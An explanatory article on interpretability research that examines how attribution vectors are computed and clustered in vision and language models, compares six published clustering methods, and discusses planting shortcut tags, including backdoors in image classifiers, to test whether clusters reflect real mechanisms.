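# Testing whether clusters of neural-network attributions reflect real mechanisms

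## Attribution vectors and what a cluster of them claims

A neural network is a chain of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. Interpretability researchers try to work out what the intermediate numbers represent and how the network uses them. The natural thing to study is a single unit, which can be a neuron, channel or learned feature. Researchers can read and change its activation, which is its numerical value on a given input. But many units are polysemantic, meaning they take high values for several unrelated things. *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Hesse, Fischer and colleagues, 2025) describes one such channel in ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier. The channel activates strongly for both digital clocks and cauliflowers, so its activation alone does not reveal which of the two is in the picture.

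An attribution method scores every input, or every unit in a lower layer, by how much it contributed to one chosen quantity, such as a unit's activation. Researchers collect these lists of scores over many images, cluster them, and interpret each cluster as a separate concept or mechanism. But an algorithm such as k-means, when set to find two clusters, will return two from almost any data, even data with no distinct groups. The clustering alone therefore cannot show whether the clusters match anything in the network.

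### Three ways to compute an attribution

The attribution target is the quantity chosen for explanation, which can be a network output, such as the score for the class "cauliflower", or the activation of a hidden unit. For a target S and inputs x₁ to x_N, *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) defines an attribution as a list of scores R₁ to R_N, one per input. This list is the attribution vector, which some authors call a footprint or a profile. The inputs can be pixels or lower-layer units, and the same formulas apply to both. All the formulas use the gradient or something close to it. The gradient is the rate at which S changes when one input changes slightly and the others stay fixed.

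Input times gradient is the simplest method:

Rᵢ = xᵢ × ∂S/∂xᵢ

Gradient times input multiplies each input's value by the derivative of the target with respect to that input. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) compares this to debugging a linear model by looking at each coefficient times its feature value. When the inputs are hidden units, the method is usually called gradient times activation. Between two adjacent layers, the score is exactly what a lower unit contributes to an upper unit's value before the nonlinearity, because that value is a weighted sum of the activations below it plus a constant. Each contribution is a weight times an activation, and *DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) computes its vectors directly from that product.

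Integrated gradients compares the input x with a baseline x′, a reference value that stands for the absence of each feature:

Rᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂S(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Integrated gradients averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x, so it also gives credit to features whose gradient is near zero at x. The scores add up to S(x) − S(x′), a property called completeness. For images, Sundararajan and colleagues suggest a black picture as the baseline. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, point out that the method does not determine this choice, and a different baseline can give different scores. Multiplying the input by the gradient implicitly uses a baseline of zero. Sundararajan and colleagues also argued that their method is the only one with certain desirable properties. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn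 (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, report that other researchers found counterexamples, and give new proofs of uniqueness under several sets of axioms within a limited class of methods.

Layer-wise relevance propagation, from Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, starts with the target's value and hands it down one layer at a time. If unit k holds relevance Rₖ, then the lower unit i, with activation aᵢ and weight wᵢₖ into k, receives

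Rᵢ←ₖ = Rₖ × aᵢwᵢₖ / Σₕ aₕwₕₖ

Each unit splits its relevance among the units below it in proportion to what they fed in, so the total stays the same from layer to layer. Bach and colleagues define the method by constraints like these, which several rules satisfy. One common version, the ε-rule, adds a small stabilising term to the denominator. Ancona and colleagues proved that it equals input times gradient when all the nonlinearities are ReLUs, which pass positive values through unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. In such a network, the two methods must give the same result, so their agreement gives no extra support to a cluster.

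### A network small enough to check by hand

Take two lower units, u1 and u2, that feed one upper unit A:

A = ReLU(u1 + u2)

Suppose u1 measures the shape of an object and u2 measures a small coloured tag that an experimenter added to some of the training images. The tag is a planted shortcut that predicts the label but has nothing to do with the task. The shape alone drives A on a clean image, and the tag alone drives it on a tagged image.

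| Image | u1 (shape) | u2 (tag) | A | Attribution vector for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 2 | 0 | 2 | (2, 0) |
| Tagged | 0 | 2 | 2 | (0, 2) |

The sum u1 + u2 is 2 in both rows, so the ReLU is active and the gradient of A with respect to each lower unit is 1. Input times gradient therefore gives the attribution vector (2, 0) for the clean image and (0, 2) for the tagged one. Integrated gradients with a zero baseline gives the same vectors because the slope is 1 along the whole path. Relevance propagation also gives these vectors because it assigns all the relevance of 2 to the one active lower unit. The activation of A is identical on the two images, but their attribution vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.

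Because both weights are 1, the attribution vectors here equal the activations of the lower layer. Adding a third lower unit shows why attributions are still useful. Suppose u3 measures the amount of sky in the background and its weight into A is zero. A clean image without sky has lower activations (2, 0, 0), a clean image with plenty of sky has (2, 0, 5), and a tagged image without sky has (0, 2, 0). The two clean images are 5 apart, but the clean and tagged images without sky are only about 2.8 apart, so clustering the activations would pair the wrong images. The attribution vectors for the two clean images are both (2, 0, 0), because sky contributes nothing to A. *PURE* (Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues, 2024) reports this effect in real ResNets, where activation distances between images shifted with unrelated content such as aeroplanes or boats.

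Attribution vectors separate less cleanly in real networks than in the toy one. For the clock-and-cauliflower channel, Hesse and colleagues averaged the attribution vectors over the images of each class and got a cosine similarity of 0.47 between the two averages. They count a channel as polysemantic if this similarity is below 0.5, so this channel only just qualifies. The two classes appear to share a good part of their lower-layer support. Hesse and colleagues also used the class labels to form the two groups, whereas a clustering algorithm has to find the groups without labels.

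### Clusters of examples, of activations and of units

Attribution scores form a grid with one row per image and one column per lower-layer unit. A cluster's meaning depends on the attribution target and on whether the researcher groups rows or columns.

When the target is a network output, a cluster of rows is a cluster of input examples. *Software for dataset-wide XAI* (Anders, Neumann and colleagues, 2026) provides tools for spectral relevance analysis, which groups images by their attribution maps to find "prediction strategies". The claim is that the network reaches the same answer in different ways on different groups of images. For example, it might recognise horses by their outline in one group and by a photographer's watermark in another. Researchers call a strategy like the second "Clever Hans", after a horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's body language.

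When the target is a hidden unit, each member of a cluster is an occasion on which that unit was strongly active, either a whole image or a single location within one. *PURE* and *DUNE* both cluster this way, and the claim is that one polysemantic neuron carries several concepts, each with its own set of upstream units. Bağcı and colleagues assume that if two distinct concepts activate the same unit, the model should have used different upstream circuits. Reading concepts off clusters requires the converse, that different upstream patterns indicate different concepts. But a dog seen from the front and the same dog seen from the side could easily activate the unit through different lower units and still be one concept. Dreyer and colleagues make the stronger assumption that every pure feature has a unique sub-graph of the network, which would justify the converse if true.

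Grouping the columns gives clusters of units. In the two-unit example, u1 has the scores (2, 0) over the clean and tagged images and u2 has (0, 2), so they fall into different clusters. In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) cluster neurons in a language model by both what drives each neuron and which outputs it pushes up or down. The claim is now about a division of labour, in which the units in one cluster do the same job. In *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) point out that a highly active unit can count against an output, so a unit's effect on outputs matters here. They use integrated gradients to score how much each hidden unit contributes to the network's highest class score.

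### Turning the claim into something testable

Words like "concept", "strategy" and "mechanism" are too vague to test. A testable claim about a cluster has two parts. First, its members depend on shared inputs and units. Second, changing those units changes the behaviour of the members but not of anything outside the cluster. For a cluster of examples, the behaviour is the network's prediction on them. For a cluster of one neuron's activations, it is that neuron's value, and for a cluster of units, it is the outputs those units supposedly drive.

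The toy network satisfies both parts. Setting u2 to zero reduces A from 2 to 0 on the tagged image and leaves it at 2 on the clean one. The phrase "leaves the rest alone" matters because damaging a unit that everything depends on will change the members of any cluster.

Published work often supports its clusters with something weaker, for example a silhouette score. For each point, let a be its mean distance to the other members of its own cluster, and b its mean distance to the members of the nearest other cluster. The point's silhouette is

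s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

and the score for the whole clustering is the average over all points. It runs from −1 to 1, and high values mean compact, well separated groups. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) uses it to choose the number of clusters when it groups the image patches that activate one neuron. The score is undefined for a single cluster, so a procedure that relies on it alone can never return the answer "one mechanism".

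A clustering can have a good silhouette score even when the attribution vectors don't form separate groups. Suppose we modify the toy network so that the tag comes in every strength from absent to full, and the images have u = (2 − t, t) with t spread evenly between 0 and 2. A still equals 2 on every image, and the attribution vectors (2 − t, t) fill a line segment with no gaps. With two clusters, k-means cuts the segment at its midpoint, and the mean silhouette is about 0.63. Setting u2 to zero now lowers A by 0.5 on average in the "shape" cluster and by 1.5 in the "tag" cluster. Both clusters depend on both units, to different degrees, and the algorithm creates the boundary between them. A clustering can also score higher while being less useful. With 64 clusters, Arora and colleagues chose a variant with a silhouette of 0.19 over one with 0.27, because the higher-scoring variant more often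 grouped neurons with opposite effects on the output.

Plots have a similar problem. Dreyer and colleagues checked for distinct clusters by looking at a UMAP embedding, a two-dimensional plot designed to keep neighbouring points together. UMAP does not preserve the distances between far-apart groups, so the gaps in the plot are a poor measure of separation. More fundamentally, both the plot and the silhouette score are calculated only from the attribution vectors, so the plot can still show distinct clusters when the attribution method has credited the wrong units.

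A readable label at least adds some outside information, since a person or another model has looked at the cluster's members and found something in common. This shows that the members resemble each other, but it doesn't identify a cause inside the network. Dreyer and colleagues measured interpretability by how close together the image patches in a cluster lie according to CLIP, a separate vision model. Their attribution clusters scored better than clusters of activations, but clusters made with DINOv2, another outside vision model with no access to the ResNet's lower units, scored slightly better still. A grouping can therefore look coherent without containing any information about how the network works. Dreyer and colleagues leave evaluation in controlled settings to future work.

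Evidence from language models supports the same conclusion. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on ordinary language models and on models with random weights. Sparse autoencoders are auxiliary networks that re-express a model's activations as a larger set of learned features. In many settings, automatic scores for how well a written explanation fits a feature were similar for both kinds of model. A model that has learned nothing can therefore still yield features that are easy to describe. The study examined learned features rather than clusters of attributions, but the same caution applies to clusters.

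Experimenters can look for the missing evidence with three tests. In the first, they plant a shortcut in the training data, confirm that the trained model relies on it, and check whether a cluster separates examples with the shortcut from those without it. In the second, called ablation, they replace the activations of the units tied to a cluster with zero, an average or a value from another example, and measure what changes inside and outside the cluster. In the third, they repeat the clustering with a different attribution method or baseline and measure how closely the new groups match the old ones.

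## How attribution vectors are clustered

Published methods for clustering attribution vectors use different algorithms and group different things, and one produces overlapping patterns instead of separate clusters. A test that suits one method may not make sense for another.

### PURE: splitting one neuron into several

The simplest procedure is PURE, which Dreyer and colleagues designed to split a polysemantic neuron into several "virtual" neurons with one concept each. They applied it to the second-to-last layer of ResNets trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The procedure has four steps for each neuron:

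1. Run the network on many images and keep the 100 that activate the neuron most strongly.
2. For each of these images, compute gradient times activation for every unit in the layer below, with the neuron's activation as the target. This gives 100 attribution vectors with one entry per lower unit.
3. Run k-means on the 100 vectors. The algorithm starts with k centre points, called centroids, and assigns each vector to the nearest one. It then moves each centroid to the mean of its vectors and repeats until the assignments stop changing.
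4. Treat each centroid as a virtual neuron. To match a new image to a virtual neuron, compute the image's attribution vector and pick the nearest centroid.

In the toy network, the attribution vectors have their centroid at (2, 0) for the clean images and at (0, 2) for the tagged images. A new image with the attribution vector (1.5, 0.5) lies about 0.7 from the clean centroid and 2.1 from the tagged centroid, so PURE matches it to the shape neuron. PURE always matches a new image to one of the centroids, even when the image activates the neuron through lower units that did not contribute to its activation on the original 100 images.

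k-means uses straight-line distance, which depends on how strongly the neuron fires as well as on which units drive it. Suppose one clean image activates the neuron weakly and has the vector (1, 0), another activates it strongly and has (5, 0), and a tagged image activates it weakly and has (0, 1). With two clusters, k-means puts the two weak images together and leaves the strong one alone, although the two clean images share a mechanism. Keeping only the 100 strongest images makes this less likely, because their activations are more alike. Cosine similarity would remove the problem, since it compares only the directions of the vectors.

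The researcher also has to choose k, the number of clusters. Dreyer and colleagues mostly used two clusters per neuron, but they describe neurons that this fit poorly. Some appeared to respond to three things, which two clusters cannot separate. Others responded to a single thing, such as chains or seashores, but k-means with k = 2 still divides their attribution vectors into two clusters.

### Checking PURE with an outside vision model

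To evaluate the virtual neurons, Dreyer and colleagues cropped each of the 100 images to the part relevant to the neuron's activation and passed the crops to CLIP. CLIP turns each crop into an embedding, a list of numbers that is usually similar for pictures with similar content. For each clustering, they then computed the intra-cluster distance, which is the mean distance between the embeddings of two crops from the same cluster, and the inter-cluster distance, which is the mean for two crops from different clusters. A good clustering has a low intra-cluster distance and a high inter-cluster distance.

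PURE's advantage over clusters of activations held for two to five clusters and in all three ResNets. Using more clusters made each one tighter but often brought them closer together. Dreyer and colleagues took this as a sign that most neurons respond mainly to one thing. They reached a similar conclusion when they clustered the CLIP embeddings themselves. Only a few hundred of the 2,048 neurons in that layer of ResNet-50 showed a large improvement from being split in two, so for most neurons a second cluster may not correspond to a second concept.

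CLIP distances are also a questionable measure of whether images share a mechanism. One neuron in ResNet-50 seemed to detect triangular shapes, which occur both in toy windmills and in dogs' ears. CLIP separated the dogs from the windmills, so a clustering that correctly kept them together would have received a worse score. In other cases, the problem may have been the attribution vectors. For two neurons, images of a single class (lacewings for one neuron, buckeyes for the other) had such similar vectors that they distorted the clustering. Both problems produce disagreement with CLIP, and the CLIP distances alone cannot show which one is responsible.

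Dreyer and colleagues acknowledge treating the embeddings of outside models as an ideal measure of interpretability. Besides the controlled evaluation, they call for a comparison with other attribution methods and clustering algorithms, and for clustering on whole circuits instead of only the layer directly below the neuron.

### ADAG: grouping neurons by what they read and what they write

ADAG clusters neurons in a language model. Arora and colleagues mainly used Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, with prompts such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives every possible next token a score called a logit. For each prompt, ADAG first adds up the five highest logits and computes how much each neuron contributed to the total. It keeps only neurons that contributed more than 0.5 per cent of the total.

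Each remaining neuron then gets two attribution vectors per prompt. The input attribution scores each token in the prompt by how much it contributes to the neuron's activation. The output contribution scores the neuron's effect on each of the top logits, with a positive score if the neuron raises the logit and a negative score if it lowers it. Both vectors are necessary because two neurons may respond to the same word but have opposite effects. For instance, when the prompt mentions Dallas, one neuron might raise the logit for "Austin" and another might lower it.

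To compare two neurons i and j on one prompt, ADAG computes the cosine similarity a between their input attributions and the cosine similarity b between their output contributions. It replaces negative values with zero and takes the harmonic mean of the two, 2ab/(a + b). The final similarity is the average over Cᵢⱼ, the set of prompts on which both neurons survived the initial selection:

Sᵢⱼ = (1/|Cᵢⱼ|) × Σ 2ab/(a + b)

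The harmonic mean is high only when both similarities are high. If a = 0.9 and b = 0.1, the ordinary mean is 0.5 but the harmonic mean is 0.18. If the neurons read the same tokens but have opposite effects, so that a = 0.9 and b = −0.8, the ordinary mean is still positive, at 0.05, but the harmonic mean is 0.

Pairs of neurons that never appear on the same prompt also get a similarity of 0, which treats missing evidence as a difference. Two neurons might do the same job for different cities, such as Dallas and Sacramento, but they would get a direct similarity of 0 if the selection never kept both on the same prompt.

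The last step is spectral clustering, which treats the similarities as the strengths of links in a network. It starts from a matrix called the normalised Laplacian:

L = I − D^(−1/2) S D^(−1/2)

Here I is the identity matrix, and D is the diagonal matrix of the row sums of S. The eigenvectors of L for its k smallest eigenvalues give each neuron k coordinates, which place strongly linked neurons close together. K-means then clusters the neurons by these coordinates. Arora and colleagues chose k by hand, using 64 for the questions about capitals and 20 for a set of prompts that lead the model to give harmful medical advice.

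### How ADAG compares with k-means

Arora and colleagues compared their algorithm with several alternatives on the questions about capitals. The alternatives were standard algorithms, including k-means, applied to the two attribution vectors joined end to end, and versions of their own method with some steps changed. They compared the results using the silhouette score and two other measures, for which lower values are better. Size imbalance is the standard deviation of the cluster sizes divided by their mean. The share of opposing pairs is the percentage of neuron pairs within a cluster in which the two neurons push every logit in opposite directions.

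| Algorithm | Size imbalance (16 / 64 clusters) | Silhouette (16 / 64) | Opposing pairs (16 / 64) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADAG: harmonic mean, normalised Laplacian | 0.34 / 0.39 | 0.07 / 0.19 | 0.1% / 0.0% |
| Ordinary mean with negatives set to zero, normalised Laplacian | 0.25 / 0.40 | −0.10 / 0.14 | 1.3% / 0.5% |
| Harmonic mean, unnormalised Laplacian | 1.91 / 3.05 | 0.09 / 0.20 | 1.3% / 11.7% |
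| k-means | 2.97 / 4.16 | −0.06 / 0.02 | 14.4% / 10.3% |
| Ward's method (repeatedly merges similar clusters) | 3.28 / 5.18 | −0.08 / −0.05 | 14.6% / 12.4% |
| Spectral clustering on straight-line distance | 3.81 / 7.12 | −0.17 / −0.18 | 20.2% / 22.5% |

k-means performed badly here because it put most of the neurons in one cluster. With 16 clusters, a size imbalance of 2.97 is only possible if a single cluster holds well over half of them. The highest possible value is about 3.9, which spectral clustering on straight-line distance nearly reached.

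Size imbalance also affects the share of opposing pairs. A cluster that contains almost every neuron also contains almost every opposing pair, so an algorithm that avoids giant clusters will tend to do better on both measures. With 64 clusters, the harmonic mean with an unnormalised Laplacian had 11.7 per cent opposing pairs, slightly more than k-means, while the ordinary mean with a normalised Laplacian had only 0.5 per cent. Much of ADAG's advantage with 64 clusters therefore seems to come from the normalisation, which discourages very uneven clusters, rather than from the harmonic mean.

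The comparison also favours ADAG by design. The silhouette score uses the cosine similarity of the attribution vectors, which ADAG's algorithm also uses and k-means does not. The harmonic mean was also chosen partly to avoid opposing pairs. Even ADAG's silhouette scores of 0.07 and 0.19 are low, so many neurons are nearly as close to another cluster as to their own. The results are a good reason to prefer ADAG to k-means for this purpose, but they provide little evidence about whether the model contains 16 or 64 distinct groups of neurons.

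An earlier study had grouped some of the neurons for the Dallas question by hand, but Arora and colleagues used those groups to score ADAG's written descriptions, not its clustering. They also ablated the clusters and measured how the model's answers changed, which provides evidence from outside the attribution vectors.

### CODEC: patterns that overlap

Hard clustering puts each item in exactly one group, which is a problem when several mechanisms operate at once. If a tagged image in the toy network also shows the shape, its attribution vector is (2, 2), which is a distance of 2 from both the shape centroid (2, 0) and the tag centroid (0, 2). k-means still assigns it to only one cluster, and the resulting label doesn't show that both units contributed.

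CODEC, short for contribution decomposition, would describe this image as the sum of two patterns, (2, 0) + (0, 2). Melander and colleagues call such patterns modes. They developed the method mainly on ResNet-50, where each channel is a detector that the network applies at every position in the image. For each of 50,000 ImageNet validation images, they used integrated gradients with ten steps to score every channel's contribution to the top logit, which is the highest class score. They then summed each channel's scores over all positions and kept only the positive part, so a mode cannot show that a channel lowered the top logit.

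This gives one contribution vector c per image, and a sparse autoencoder learns to rebuild these vectors from a limited number of modes. Its encoder gives each mode a loading zⱼ, which says how much of that mode the image contains. The autoencoder then adds the modes together:

ĉ = z₁m₁ + z₂m₂ + … + zₖmₖ

Each mode mⱼ is a list of non-negative weights, one per channel. Training adjusts the encoder and the modes to minimize the squared difference between c and ĉ. The standard setup has three times as many modes as channels. The encoder maps the loadings to values between 0 and 1 and sets any below 0.9 to zero, so each mode is effectively either on or off for a given image.

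Several modes can be on for the same image, and the same channel can have a large weight in several modes, so CODEC doesn't partition either the images or the channels. This matters for testing because common measures of agreement between clusterings, such as the adjusted Rand index, assume that each item belongs to one group. A researcher could assign each image to its strongest mode, but that would discard the overlap. Because the loadings are so close to on or off, tiny differences could also decide which mode counts as strongest.

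For each mode and each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, Melander and colleagues computed the correlation between the mode's loading and a variable equal to 1 for images of that class and 0 for all others. The same calculation works for any known property of the images, such as whether they contain a planted tag.

Modes learned from contributions correlated with classes more strongly than modes learned from activations, especially in the middle layers. They also correlated with classes more strongly than single channels did. Part of this advantage may come from the attribution target. Each image's contributions are computed from the gradient of its own top logit, so all the images that the network classifies as pandas share a target, and their vectors should be more alike for that reason alone. Activations contain no such information about the output. In a vision transformer, a different kind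 of image classifier, modes learned from activations had the higher correlations with classes in two of the three types of layer that Melander and colleagues report on.

The quality of the reconstruction also doesn't show whether contributions or activations better reflect how the network reaches its answer, because an autoencoder can summarise both well. The modes explained about 85 per cent of the variance in the contributions, and modes trained on activations explained 84 per cent of the variance in the activations. Melander and colleagues also reported ablations and checked how sensitive the modes were to the autoencoder's settings.

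### CircuitLens: letting the number of clusters vary

PURE, ADAG and CODEC require the researcher to choose the number of clusters or modes in advance, but CircuitLens, presented in *Circuit Insights* (Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues, 2025), does not. CircuitLens applies PURE's idea to language models and clusters the pieces of text, or contexts, that activate one unit. The units are features of a transcoder, an auxiliary network that imitates one layer of the model using many features, few of which are active at a time.

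For each feature, CircuitLens samples 100 contexts from the full range of activation strengths, with extra weight on the rare strong ones, whereas PURE would keep only the strongest. For each context, CircuitLens then lists the earlier features and attention heads (the parts of a language model that move information between tokens) that contributed unusually strongly to the feature's activation. It drops contributors that appear in too few contexts and compares the remaining lists using the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of contributors in both lists divided by the number in either. This similarity depends only on which contributors are listed, not on their exact scores. For example, two contexts with the contributors {p, q, r} and {p, q, s} share two out of four, so their similarity is 0.5.

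The clustering algorithm, DBSCAN, finds dense regions by joining contexts that have enough close neighbours, and it leaves out the rest as outliers. It can return several clusters, one or none, so the result can be a single mechanism. In Gemma-2-2B, features averaged 1.05 clusters in the lowest layer, 4.5 in layer 7, 2.8 in layer 12 and 2.95 in layer 21.

These counts still depend on two settings the researcher chooses for DBSCAN: how close two contexts must be to count as neighbours, and how many neighbours make a region dense. The contexts of one feature in layer 12 fell into several clusters, but when Golimblevskaia and colleagues isolated the tokens that contributed through attention heads, they found a common pattern across the clusters. The feature responded to things the text had already mentioned or marked with words such as "the" or "this", so the clusters may have been variants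 of one mechanism. Golimblevskaia and colleagues call for more work on the settings to avoid splitting features too finely.

The CircuitLens evaluation tests the clusters only indirectly. A language model describes each cluster and merges the descriptions into one for the whole feature. Another automated procedure then scores the merged description on measures such as clarity. CircuitLens often scored well, but it also hides irrelevant tokens from the language model, which could improve the descriptions even if the clusters were meaningless.

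### SpRAy and PCX: clustering whole examples

The oldest of these methods cluster images by how the network reached its final answer. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) introduced spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy). For all the images of one class, SpRAy uses layer-wise relevance propagation to score each pixel's contribution to the network's output for that class. It then shrinks the resulting heatmaps to a common size and applies spectral clustering.

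SpRAy uses the eigenvalues of the Laplacian to estimate the number of clusters. For example, suppose four images form two pairs, with a similarity of 1 within each pair and 0 between pairs. If each image's similarity to itself is ignored, the eigenvalues of the normalised Laplacian are 0, 0, 2 and 2, and the jump after the second indicates two clusters. If all four images are equally similar to one another, the eigenvalues are 0, 1.33, 1.33 and 1.33, and the jump after the first indicates one cluster. For vectors spread evenly along a line, like those from the tag of varying strength, the eigenvalues would rise gradually without a clear jump. The eigenvalues can therefore show that a set of heatmaps has no separate clusters, although someone still has to decide how large a jump counts.

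On photographs of horses, SpRAy found four clusters. In one, the heatmaps focused on the horse and rider, and in another, on hurdles and other riding equipment. The remaining two showed the classifier relying on a source tag in the corner of the image, one in portrait photographs and the other in landscape ones. Lapuschkin and colleagues confirmed this reliance by removing the tag and by adding it to a picture of a car. The tag probably produced two clusters because heatmaps record where the evidence is, and the tag's position differs between the two formats. A single shortcut can therefore occupy more than one cluster, and a test that requires exactly one cluster per shortcut would wrongly count this as a failure.

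Clustering on hidden units instead of pixels avoids some of this dependence on position. Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary*, do this with a method called PCX. For every training image of a class, they score how much each unit in a chosen hidden layer contributed to the class score. They then fit a Gaussian mixture model, which describes the vectors ν as coming from several bell-shaped clouds:

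p(ν) = λ₁N(μ₁, Σ₁) + λ₂N(μ₂, Σ₂) + …

Each cloud has a centre μ, a covariance matrix Σ that describes its shape, and a weight λ. The weights sum to one. The researcher chooses the number of clouds, and each cloud, called a prototype, represents a typical way of recognising the class. A new image belongs to the prototype under which its vector is most likely. If the vector is unlikely under every prototype, PCX flags the image as an outlier, which PURE's nearest-centroid rule has no option to do.

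The number of prototypes can determine whether a strategy is visible. In ImageNet's "carton" class, some photographs show cats in cartons, and the network had learned to use the cats as evidence for a carton. These images were outliers when there were few prototypes and got their own prototype only when the number increased.

PCX has the broadest evaluation of the six methods, including one measure, coverage, with a known correct answer. To measure coverage, Dreyer and colleagues pooled images from eight related animal classes, fitted eight prototypes, and checked whether unseen images were assigned to the right one. In ResNet-18, attribution vectors from the ε-rule of relevance propagation scored 66.5, compared with 39.5 for the strongest activation of each unit. The correct groups in this test are whole classes, and finding different strategies within one class is likely to be harder.

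Activations scored higher than attribution vectors (99.2 against 90.6) on a second measure, stability, which compares the prototypes from different subsets of the data. This may be because activation vectors have many sizeable entries and all tend to point in similar directions, so their prototypes barely change. However, the activation prototypes were much worse at identifying the correct groups.

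The coverage scores also fit the proof that the ε-rule and input times gradient are equivalent in networks with ReLUs. The two methods scored 66.5 and 66.3 in ResNet-18, but 71.3 and 50.8 in EfficientNet, which uses a different nonlinearity.

### The six methods side by side

The table sets out what each method groups and what evidence its developers gave for the groups.

| Method | What it clusters | Attribution target | Algorithm | Reported validation |
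|---|---|---|---|---|
| PURE, Dreyer and colleagues | The 100 images that most activate one neuron | The neuron's activation | k-means | CLIP distances between image crops |
| ADAG, Arora and colleagues | Neurons of a language model | Each neuron's activation, and the top logits | Spectral clustering on harmonic-mean similarity | Silhouette, size imbalance and opposing pairs; scores for descriptions; ablation |
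| CODEC, Melander and colleagues | Patterns of channel contributions, which may overlap | The highest class score | Sparse autoencoder | Reconstruction; correlation with classes; ablation; changes of settings |
| CircuitLens, Golimblevskaia and colleagues | 100 contexts that activate one transcoder feature | The feature's activation | DBSCAN on Jaccard similarity | Automated scores for written descriptions |
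| SpRAy, Lapuschkin and colleagues | Images of one class, by pixel heatmap | The class score | Spectral clustering, with jumps in the eigenvalues | Inspection of clusters; adding and removing the suspected feature |
| PCX, Dreyer and colleagues | Images of one class, by hidden-unit scores | The class score | Gaussian mixture model | Coverage, stability, sparseness and outlier detection; removal of important units |

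## Planting a shortcut and confirming that the model uses it

Lapuschkin and colleagues used SpRAy's clusters to find the source tag on the horse photographs, then confirmed its influence by removing it. But nobody knew in advance which shortcuts the classifier had learned, or could tell which ones SpRAy had missed. Planting a shortcut solves this problem, because once experimenters confirm that the network relies on the planted tag, they know before clustering which images a cluster should separate.

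### Choosing the tag and its position

A small opaque patch in a fixed corner is the easiest tag to plant and the easiest to find. If the network uses it, the heatmaps of all tagged images are bright in the same place. Tao and Shokri (2025), in *Machine Learning from Explanations*, planted squares in three ways to test a training method meant to resist shortcuts. In drawings of foxes and cats, the square was in the top left corner for foxes and the top right for cats. In drawings of triangles, the square was on the left edge if the triangle pointed up and on the right edge if it pointed down, at a random height in both cases. In photographs of two bird species, the square could be anywhere, and only its colour (red or green) predicted the species.

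Placing the tag at random makes the test harder for methods that cluster pixel heatmaps, such as SpRAy, because the tag's bright spots no longer overlap across images. It should matter less for CODEC, which sums each channel's scores over all positions. A comparison that always put the tag in the same corner would therefore favour SpRAy.

A colour tag can be harder to identify in a heatmap than a patch. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (Anders, Weber and colleagues, 2020) uses the example of handwritten digits, some of which are blue instead of white. The colour covers the same pixels as the digit's shape, so the heatmap is bright on the digit whether the network uses colour or shape. Unless the heatmap keeps the red, green and blue values separate, telling the two strategies apart requires examining the hidden units.

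The experimenter can also make a patch partly transparent. Anders and colleagues describe a tag in an image as a blend:

h(x)ᵢ = aᵢxᵢ + (1 − aᵢ)zᵢ

Here xᵢ is a pixel of the original image, zᵢ is the corresponding pixel of the tag, and aᵢ ranges from 0, which replaces the pixel with the tag, to 1, which leaves it unchanged. A faint tag is harder for the network to learn, but an opaque one can cover the object and make the real task impossible. Tao and Shokri kept their squares off the regions that distinguish the two classes, although the squares could be right beside those regions.

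In a language task, the tag can be a word, such as an unusual adverb added to positive film reviews. The test is easier with a rare word, because a common word's ordinary meaning also contributes to the prediction, and its attribution score combines that contribution with the shortcut's.

### How many images carry the tag

Let p be the share of the target class that carries the tag and q the share of the other class. If there are two classes of equal size, the probability that a tagged image belongs to the target class is p/(p + q). The correlation between the tag and the label is

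r = (p − q) / (2√(m(1 − m))), where m = (p + q)/2

| Target class tagged (p) | Other class tagged (q) | Tagged images that belong to the target class | Correlation with the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | 100% | 0.23 |
| 50% | 0% | 100% | 0.58 |
| 98% | 2% | 98% | 0.96 |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 |

In the first row, every image with the tag belongs to the target class, but 90 per cent of that class doesn't have the tag. The network has to learn the real features to classify the untagged images, and those features work on the tagged ones too, so it may hardly use the tag. In the third row, a network that uses only the tag gets 98 per cent of the training images right.

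Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, used a shortcut that predicts the label in 98 per cent of the training images. In Square, one of their synthetic datasets, the task is to judge the brightness of a square, and the shortcut is the brightness of the background. Their test set contains every combination of class and shortcut equally often, so a network that used only the shortcut would be 98 per cent accurate on the training images but 50 per cent accurate on the test set.

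Tagging a high proportion of the target class's training images encourages the model to rely on the tag but leaves few clean images in that class to compare with the tagged ones. At 100 per cent there are none, so clustering has no clean group to separate from the tagged one. The experimenter can avoid this by training with a high proportion of tagged images and then clustering a separate set in which half of the target class carries the tag.

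### Clever Hans artefacts and backdoors

The tag's effect also depends on what else is in the tagged images. Anders and colleagues distinguish Clever Hans artefacts from backdoors. A Clever Hans artefact appears alongside the valid features of one class, or of a few. For example, some of the training images labelled 0 might be blue, and all of those blue images show real zeros. With a backdoor, an attacker adds the tag to images of other classes and changes their labels to the target class. The training set might then contain a blue 3 and a blue 7, both labelled 0.

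Only the colour of the blue 3 supports the label 0, so the network must either let the colour override the shape or memorise the image to classify it as 0. With the blue zeros, the network could ignore the colour and still classify every image correctly. Anders and colleagues therefore expect a Clever Hans artefact to influence the network much less and to be harder to detect.

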